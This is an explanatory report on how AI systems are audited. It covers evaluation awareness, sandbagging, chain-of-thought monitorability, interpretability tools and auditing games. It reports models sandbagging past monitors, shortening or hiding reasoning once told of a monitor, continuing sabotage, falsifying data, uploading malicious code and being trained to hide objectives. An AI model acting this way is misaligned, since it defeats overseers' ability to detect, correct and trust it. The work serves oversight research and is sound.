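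When reviewers have more alerts than they can handle, they may read them less carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. Once alerts exceed that maximum, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. To help with the backlog, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks alarms by how likely they are to be false. Every alarm stays in force until a person has reviewed it, since a high rank does not show that a session was safe.

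### What a test with no failures rules out

Testers often report that a model never failed. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When this bound is small, it is about 3/*n*.

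A thousand trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which would allow up to 30,000 harmful sessions a day out of 10 million. The actual rate in the example is one in 100,000. To rule out a rate that high, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

When OpenAI launched Astra, it announced that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on that test, but zero failures in 100 trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%, and zero in 10,000 with a rate of 0.03%. Six days later, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

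OpenAI also ran a much larger test, in which Astra replayed the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. The monitor raised no flags at the highest severity level, reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. This puts an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the rate of such flags, or roughly 550 a day among 10 million daily sessions. The true rate of such actions could be higher if the monitor misses some.

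The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and it may not hold for even a slightly different prompt. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified data. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about eleven times that bound.

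Trials also need to be independent, since a thousand variants of one scenario may provide little more evidence than a single trial. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to report full results from a set of tests for blackmail and other extreme behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests were many similar versions of three scenarios, and the model had often written that it recognised them as tests.

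### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not its output mentions this. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will fail more often in real use than in testing. Running more tests does not solve this, because they also show only how the model behaves when tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models often recognise tests, and provides a way to measure how well models do this and how easily they can identify each test. In Apollo Research's evaluation, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for the work. Because of the short time and the high rates of test awareness, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial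 evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal states as well as in its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much to adjust the audit's results.

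Some experiments measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that changed how much a model reasoned about being in a test. Suppressing this reasoning increased covert misbehaviour, and adding it reduced misbehaviour. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

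Other results suggest that the effect of suspecting a test varies. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models in chat and as controllers of simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. Yet in one episode the model suspected a test, considered that refusing might be the correct answer, and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. Anthropic reported only modest behavioural effects for Claude Sonnet 5, although its internal states largely distinguished tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between recognising a test and behaving differently in open models, though it examined the behaviour change in depth in just one model. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that the effect on behaviour depends on how a model thinks about the test,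 so a single awareness rate can be misleading.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, where it wrote malicious code for open-source projects outside the scope of its task. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real projects. But it is unsafe to assume this, since other models had already mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

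More realistic tests can reduce models' awareness that they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed its past coding tasks, Astra showed this awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which several models had produced. After OpenAI excluded the tasks where either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had voiced any awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain this difference, though unspoken awareness could still affect it.

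Another option is to study models in ordinary use. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it does not think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors can use samples from real use to estimate how often a known failure occurs, and designed tests to see how a model behaves in situations that have not yet arisen.

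### Sandbagging

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. Sandbagging undermines tests for dangerous skills in particular, because a low score on them is reassuring.

OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging by asking models to do it. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform. OpenAI used a monitor to look for signs of this in their chains of thought. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

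These experiments show that Astra can sandbag without detection, but not that it does so without being instructed to. Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. That is one well-placed researcher's suspicion, and the monitoring results make it difficult to confirm or dismiss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar uncertainties among its limitations, noting that its models' hidden abilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes. Researchers have begun using blind exercises to test whether access to a model's internals helps auditors identify sandbagging.

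### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in what they can detect, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how well the company performed, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs and dates below are rough estimates from January 2026.

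| Level | Length and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, chains of thought, some internal information | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
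| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year; early 2027 at best |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, inspections at short notice | Nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year; late 2027 at best |

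The first two levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that managers followed the release procedure. Neither audit would rule out a secret training run. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, less than the few weeks that even an AAL-1 audit usually takes.

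A lower-level audit can also be accurate about one system, such as a public chatbot, but misleading about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

AAL-3 is not yet feasible because the auditor would need to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, detect undisclosed training automatically and interpret the internals of every model. Someone other than the company would also have to pay, and an oversight body would have to read the unredacted reports. AAL-4 has to work against a well-funded company that is trying to cheat, so it requires hardware that can prove what it has run and laboratories that take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Some of the underlying tools have been tested only in small trials. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic worked with the software organisation OpenMined to test secure enclaves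 for evaluations, using small systems that were not in real use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. This is a reasonable start, but AAL-2 relies on the company being honest, so it would not be enough to verify an agreement between rivals to slow AI development.

### Why findings expire

A developer may replace a model before an audit of it is finished. Anthropic released new versions of Claude Fable on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026, the last announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An AAL-2 audit that began in September could easily have ended after a newer version had replaced the model. Smaller changes, such as a looser filter or a new tool, also matter, even if the weights stay the same.

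New evidence can also make a finding outdated. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose that continuous assurance match each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated monitors would track what changes fastest, such as filters and settings. Each certificate would name the model version, safeguards and form of deployment it covers, and a material change to any of these would downgrade the certificate until auditors had reviewed the change.

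There is no consensus on which changes are material. If every update suspended a certificate, customers might start to ignore suspensions, much as reviewers ignore a monitor with too many false alarms. A looser rule would let many small changes add up without a review. Companies could help by telling auditors about planned changes, but auditors would still need their own monitoring to find unreported ones.

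### Could audits become a checklist?

Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Auditors may inspect what is easiest to see instead of what is most dangerous, and companies may learn to produce the documents auditors expect. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

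One reply is to give auditors more discretion. Brundage and colleagues would let them choose their own methods, widen an audit when they find something suspicious, and draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. They would also protect the test criteria so that companies cannot prepare for them. But discretion makes audits harder to compare, and the field still lacks detailed criteria that everyone accepts. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want a standard process and a separate body to check the auditors' work.

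Another response is to test whether the checks work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing human reviewers with planted errors, as Anthropic did in its trial with developers. An oversight body could likewise test auditors by planting a flaw in a system before an audit. Auditors who only confirmed that the right documents existed would probably miss it.

Checklists are still useful for known kinds of failure. A required check that the test environment had no internet connection could have prevented the Anthropic break-ins during cybersecurity tests. It would have been much harder to anticipate that 1,200 isolated OpenAI agents would find a way to exchange messages, so auditors also need time to investigate things that are not on the list.

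## How researchers read a model's internal states

A log of an agent's actions can show a wrong answer without showing whether the model had worked out the right one. To learn more, overseers can read the reasoning the model wrote down or study its activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. Researchers call the study of these internal computations interpretability. Its tools range from a short formula that checks for one property to a second AI model that describes activations in sentences.

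### What a chain of thought leaves out

The chain of thought is the easiest evidence to use, because a person or another AI model can simply read it. OpenAI measures how much this helps by giving a model a task and then asking a second model, the monitor, what the first one did. For example, did it cheat on a programming task that had no honest solution? The monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions, or both. Its score is

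(share of real cases it catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears),

so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. In these tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions.

The written reasoning is still incomplete. A model runs its input through all its layers before it writes each word, so it can finish some steps without writing anything. It can also write down reasons that had little to do with its answer. In one of OpenAI's health tests, researchers added a patient's opinion to the question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its chain of thought looked independent of the opinion.

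Training can make the problem worse. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or may only learn to stop writing about it. Researchers therefore warn developers against rewarding chains of thought for looking harmless.

Researchers sometimes cannot tell whether a model believes what it writes in its chain of thought. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package during a cybersecurity test, it repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. But Anthropic reported that the environment offered clear evidence that the model was on the real internet. The chain of thought alone does not show whether the model misread that evidence or wrote down a convenient excuse.

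People outside the company may have even less to read, because developers often provide only a summary of the reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

An early warning came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic tested the model by starting it partway through a record in which an agent had already begun to undermine a research project in small ways. According to *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card*, an early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newsletter article *Anthropic Used the Forbidden Technique to Train Mythos* reports that in the small share of cases where the sabotage continued, Mythos Preview's output did not match its written reasoning 65%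 of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6.

OpenAI then reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed and were sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but remained on two others, including the health test with the patient's opinion.

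The table compares the two models on abilities that could help a model avoid a monitor.

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction about how to write its chain of thought (OpenAI, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in the UK AI Security Institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve half the time without written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

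The instructions in OpenAI's test are unrelated to the problem. For instance, a model might have to reason entirely in lowercase letters. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and its answer was correct. The institute cautioned that its estimate for maths problems could be too high if some of the problems had appeared in Astra's training data.

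Astra sometimes wrote less when it knew about a monitor, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything. In the test where OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a sentence telling Astra that this monitor was present. Astra wrote much shorter chains of thought, some successful attacks came with no written reasoning, and the monitor missed some of them.

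However, Astra could not hide long reasoning. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve difficult maths problems, which took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, while it worked on software. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the extra work. Chains of thought therefore remain useful for catching plans that a model cannot work out silently, but there will be fewer of those if silent reasoning keeps improving.

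The cause of the decline is disputed. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's chains of thought, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause its greater control over them. A review of Astra's system card expresses doubt that the decline has so little to do with "recurrent depth", a technique new to Astra. A model with recurrent depth can pass its activations through the same layers several times before writing a word, which lets it do more reasoning without writing it down.

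Anthropic has found a similar trend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". Both companies are now searching activations for information that the text leaves out.

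### Probes

A probe checks a model's activations for one property, such as deception. To build one, researchers collect and label many honest and deceptive answers from the model. For each answer, they record the activations at a chosen layer. An algorithm then works out how strongly each number in the activations indicates deception or honesty. The researchers choose a score above which the probe raises an alert, and test the probe on situations unlike those in the labelled examples.

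Written as a formula, the probe is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here h is the list of numbers in the activation, and w is a list of the same length that holds the probe's own weights. To calculate w·h, the probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. To fit the probe, the algorithm chooses w and b to make the average of

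−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible, where y is 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one. A confident mistake makes this quantity very large. The model under study does not change.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and fitting produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1.

| Answer | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled honest | (0.5, 1.0) | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Labelled deceptive | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
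| New, without a label | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The probe would flag the new answer at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A p of 0.62 doesn't mean the answer has a 62% chance of being deceptive, because deception may be much rarer in ordinary use than among the labelled examples.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested this method at Apollo Research in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They built probes for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using simple examples such as statements the model made after being told to be honest or to lie. They then tried the probes on more realistic deception, including a simulated trader that concealed insider trading and a model that deliberately did badly on a safety test.

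When the researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. This is impressive for such a simple formula, especially since the test situations differed from the training examples. But a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a service with millions of sessions a day, and the researchers judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

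Probes need little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations they read. Their main weakness is that they depend on labelled examples. A developer can tell a model to lie and label the result, but it has few confirmed examples of a frontier model deceiving people without being told to. A probe may also learn to recognise something that merely accompanies deception, such as a conversation about fraud. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe can find information in the activations that the model does not use. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations along the direction the probe has found and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

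### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what researchers chose to look for. To discover what else is in a model's activations, they can use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations down into patterns without labelled examples.

A single number in an activation usually responds to several unrelated things. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation by adding together a few of these. It is called "sparse" because only a few features are active at once.

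The process has two steps. An encoder first decides how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder then uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The list f contains the strength of every feature, and ReLU turns negative strengths into zero. Each column of W_d holds the pattern of one feature, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. In a common version, training adjusts all the W and b values to reduce

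‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The left term is the squared error in the rebuilt activation. The right term penalises using many or strong features, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

For example, suppose the activation is (1.3, 1.6) and the available features are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Using 1.3 of A and 1.6 of B rebuilds the activation exactly, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × (1.3 + 1.6) = 0.29. Using 2 of C gives (1.2, 1.6), which has a squared error of 0.01, so the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.21. Training therefore favours using C alone, which the researchers hope corresponds to a concept the model uses.

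The features come without names. To label one, a researcher or an AI model reads the passages on which it is most active and describes what they have in common. If these passages are all about people hiding information, the label might be "concealment". The label is based on only the strongest examples, so the feature might respond to something else when it is weakly active, or it might be inactive in many cases of concealment.

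Researchers also can't tell from the label what the model does with the feature, so they need to study the feature's effects as well as the text that activates it. A "concealment" feature could be active because the model is hiding something, because the user is asking about a spy novel, or because the model has detected that somebody else is lying. Researchers can strengthen the feature artificially and see whether the model starts to conceal things. In preliminary work reported in the May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a feature's connections to later parts of the network predicted whether changing it would steer the model's behaviour.

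Rebuilding activations from an autoencoder's features also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An auditor who looked only at the features could miss a dangerous plan that depended on the lost information.

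Another method, the Jacobian lens, gives an auditor words instead of features. It estimates how small changes in a middle layer affect what the model later writes, and uses the average over many texts to translate an activation into a list of words. An October 2026 update from Anthropic describes an improved version that discards noisy groups of activations. In tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The list can show that a concept is present, but the auditor must still work out how the concepts fit together.

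### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method, the natural language autoencoder, that translates activations into whole sentences. It consists of two language models. The activation verbaliser receives an activation from the model under study and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor receives only this description and tries to rebuild the original activation. If the description omits important information, the reconstructor will usually do badly.

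Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes how training begins with uninformative descriptions and poor reconstructions. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model under study, collect its activations and train the two language models together. In symbols, the verbaliser V turns an activation h into a text t = V(h), and the reconstructor R turns the text into ĥ = R(t). Training reduces the average of

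‖h − R(V(h))‖².

The researchers train the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It generates different descriptions and learns to write more of those that lead to accurate reconstructions. As the reconstructions improved, the descriptions also became more informative, although the training did not reward this directly.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe using the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They found evidence of evaluation awareness that Claude had not expressed. In one test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had recognised the scenario as artificial, even where it hadn't written this.

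An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. The method's descriptions also helped the researchers trace this problem to the model's training data. This was probably an easier use of the method than detecting hidden intentions, because the researchers could check the suspected data directly.

Anthropic used activation verbalisers again for Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning* reports that the verbalisers indicated the model recognised a test without saying so in about 29% of test sessions. An auditor who relied on the chain of thought would have missed these cases. But the figure is an estimate, because it depends on how often the verbalisers are right.

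### Why readable text can still be wrong

The verbaliser is a language model, and it can write convincing sentences that are false. Training rewards it for text that helps the reconstructor, but a description can be good enough for reconstruction and still include an invented detail. Suppose the description is "the model is planning to delete a file because it resents its user." The reconstructor might use the words about deletion and ignore the claim about resentment. An auditor can't easily tell which part of the sentence the activation supports.

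*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* adds that the description can depend on the layer the researchers choose, and recommends independent checks before an auditor reports a repeated theme as a finding. The auditor could compare several layers, see whether a probe gives the same result, or look for the supposed cause in the training data.

Researchers can also edit the description. If it indicates that the model is planning to end a line of verse with a particular word, they can replace that word, have the reconstructor turn the edited text into an activation, and put that activation into the model. If the model then writes the new word, the description captured something that affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic changed some outputs this way. This is good evidence for those examples, but an auditor can't assume the next description will be equally accurate.

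Developers could make the method less reliable by training on its results. A model that was rewarded for activations with harmless descriptions might learn to produce them without becoming harmless, just as it can learn to write a harmless-looking chain of thought. Developers who want an activation monitor to remain useful for audits therefore have a reason not to train models to satisfy it.

Anyone can try the method on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. The site also links to code for training new versions. To apply the method to a closed model such as Claude, outsiders need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals.

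### From full explanation to usable tools

For years, many interpretability researchers hoped to explain in full how a neural network works. With such an explanation of a frontier model, an auditor might be able to search for a dangerous goal directly instead of waiting for the model to act on it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the subject, said that the most ambitious version of this hope was probably dead. He saw no realistic path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI models are thinking.

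Nanda's team had already found, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), that ordinary probes were better at recognising harmful requests in new situations than probes built on a sparse autoencoder's features. The more complicated method was not worth the extra work, at least on that task.

In December 2025, the team announced a move to "pragmatic interpretability". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measuring progress on today's models. A researcher would pick a test task that stands in for the larger goal and start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model, reading its chain of thought or fitting a probe. The researcher would use more complex tools only if these failed. In a talk on the change, Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's research on evaluation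 awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where the simple method of adding a direction to the activations worked better than complex methods.

One commenter on the announcement objects to the strategy because people can rarely predict how a major scientific breakthrough will be useful, and questions whether Newton or Darwin could have justified their work this way. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that research will survive because it scores well on chosen tasks, even if it explains little. It argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence and the verbaliser may invent what it reports.

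This criticism is too harsh when a description leads to a cause that researchers can check, as it did with the language fault in Opus 4.6. It is more persuasive for hidden intentions, where there may be nothing to check the description against. Test tasks have a related weakness. Researchers usually know the right answer because they planted the problem themselves, so a tool that succeeds may still miss a problem nobody planted. The researchers' plan leaves some room for curiosity-driven work but still calls for validating it on a test task.

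Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its team had concentrated on developing a complete account of how models work, but Lindsey writes that it now gives more attention to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative, and another is that the number of incidents to investigate is growing. After a model has broken into a real system, investigators want to know what it had recognised about its situation and what led it to act, and its activations may contain evidence of both. The team also continues basic research into how models think and how training shapes their behaviour.

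In the June 2026 issue of its updates, Anthropic still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and described work on averaging activations over a whole turn of a conversation. Averaging could suit an auditor who needs to search many long records more than one who wants to explain a single word.

Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on its methods for translating activations into text. Lindsey reports that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. They can flag a session whose chain of thought looks innocent, but when they flag nothing, Anthropic still needs other safeguards, such as limits on what the agent can reach.

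## Whether access to internals helps auditors find hidden problems

To measure whether auditors do better with access to a model's internals, researchers need a model whose hidden problem they already know. Nobody has a complete list of a released model's hidden problems, so researchers usually train a hidden behaviour into an ordinary model and call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In an auditing game, investigators who do not know the behaviour try to find it with a given set of tools, and the researchers count how often investigators succeed with each set.

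In most of these experiments, auditors benefited more from training data, permission to retrain the model, or better ways of prompting it than from access to its activations.

### An objective hidden in the training data

In 2025, Anthropic trained a Claude model to exploit the errors of reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first gave it invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and hide why it did so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

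The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* notes that earlier successes with this model depended on access to its training data. That data contained the invented documents, so an auditor who searched for the right words could read the explanation there.

In a follow-up, AI agents replaced the human teams. They succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the data. In a real audit, the relevant data could be extremely rare, or no particular documents might be responsible for the problem.

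### Two sandbagging models among five

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, some of which "sandbagged", or deliberately underperformed, while the rest were honest decoys. A "blue team" of similar size had to tell them apart. In a trial game with simple models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, was moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model.

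The final game used five new models: two sandbaggers and three decoys. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model unless its input began with a secret password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation. One decoy overused double negatives, another switched languages, and the third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing.

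The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and run probes for deception. It judged only one model correctly. It suspected all three decoys and reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The probes had given Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The team had another 80 person-hours in which the rules also let it train the models. It trained a model on one correct answer to a test question and looked for a jump in the model's score. This exposed Cedar and helped clear one decoy. But the team had no time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, and it became less suspicious of Oak. Its final verdicts were right for two of the five models.

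The table separates the blind results from what the researchers found once they knew the answers.

| Method | Blind | After the answers were known |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and prompts | Raised a correct suspicion of Oak, but missed Cedar and accused every decoy | Still unreliable |
| Deception probes | Pointed to Cedar; also reacted to double negatives | A better baseline would have removed a false alarm about one decoy; Oak still escaped |
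| Training on one correct answer | Exposed Cedar; also raised some honest models' scores | Raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by 35 percentage points |
| Sparse autoencoders | Not tried | Showed some suspicious patterns in both sandbaggers |
| Adding noise to the weights | Not tried | Tended to raise scores more where models sandbagged, but inconsistently |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence, because researchers who know the answer can tell which of many signals to trust. For example, they examined the honest model from which both sandbagging models came, and found that its most active pattern during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests. A team that didn't know the model was honest might have taken this pattern for a sign of sandbagging.

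Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on removing sandbagging, which proved easier than detecting it. Training on one correct example restored both sandbagging models' full performance on the task the example came from. This might not work on a model that behaves well during training to avoid having its habits changed, and for tasks such as open-ended research there may be no correct answer to train on.

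The game may also have been too hard because the red team trained sandbagging directly into the models, so the models did not have to reason about it in writing. A model that had to work out when to underperform might reveal that reasoning in its chain of thought. The exercise also had only ten models across both games and a single blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate for any method.

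### Why prompting won in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead of people so that they could compare tools over thousands of runs. Their benchmark, released in February 2026, contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or passing off fake solutions to programming problems. The researchers implanted each behaviour with example conversations in some versions and with documents describing it in others. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

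The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool had the model continue pieces of raw text outside the conversation format, which can reveal things it hides when answering as an assistant. When a second AI model wrote many different openings for this tool, the success rate rose to 58.0%. Two related tools, which had the model write the user's next message or continue an answer the investigator had begun, reached 53.2% and 51.6% with the same kind of help. Without that help, none of the three tools did better than chat.

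Tools that read or changed activations did less well. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

A tool can mislead an investigator. One tool altered activations to make a model more honest, but the model often admitted to faults it did not have. The investigator wasted time on these, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In another case, a sparse autoencoder correctly pointed to programming contests, but the investigator asked only general questions about code and missed the fake solutions.

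The same tool helped with a model that had learned to oppose AI regulation. The tool's labels led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and successful runs rose from 1 in 16 to 8. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 in 16.

These results compare finished tools more than kinds of access. A second AI model operated the winning tools, while the investigator often neglected or misused tools it had to operate itself. A more capable investigator might make better use of activations. The winning tools also required more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives, so the benchmark does not show that access to a public product is enough for auditors.

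### Why natural language autoencoders did better on another test

In May 2026, Anthropic reported a better result for its natural language autoencoder. It gave an AI auditor the tool, but not the training data, to investigate the model with the hidden objective. The auditor found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3%, even when it had other interpretability tools.

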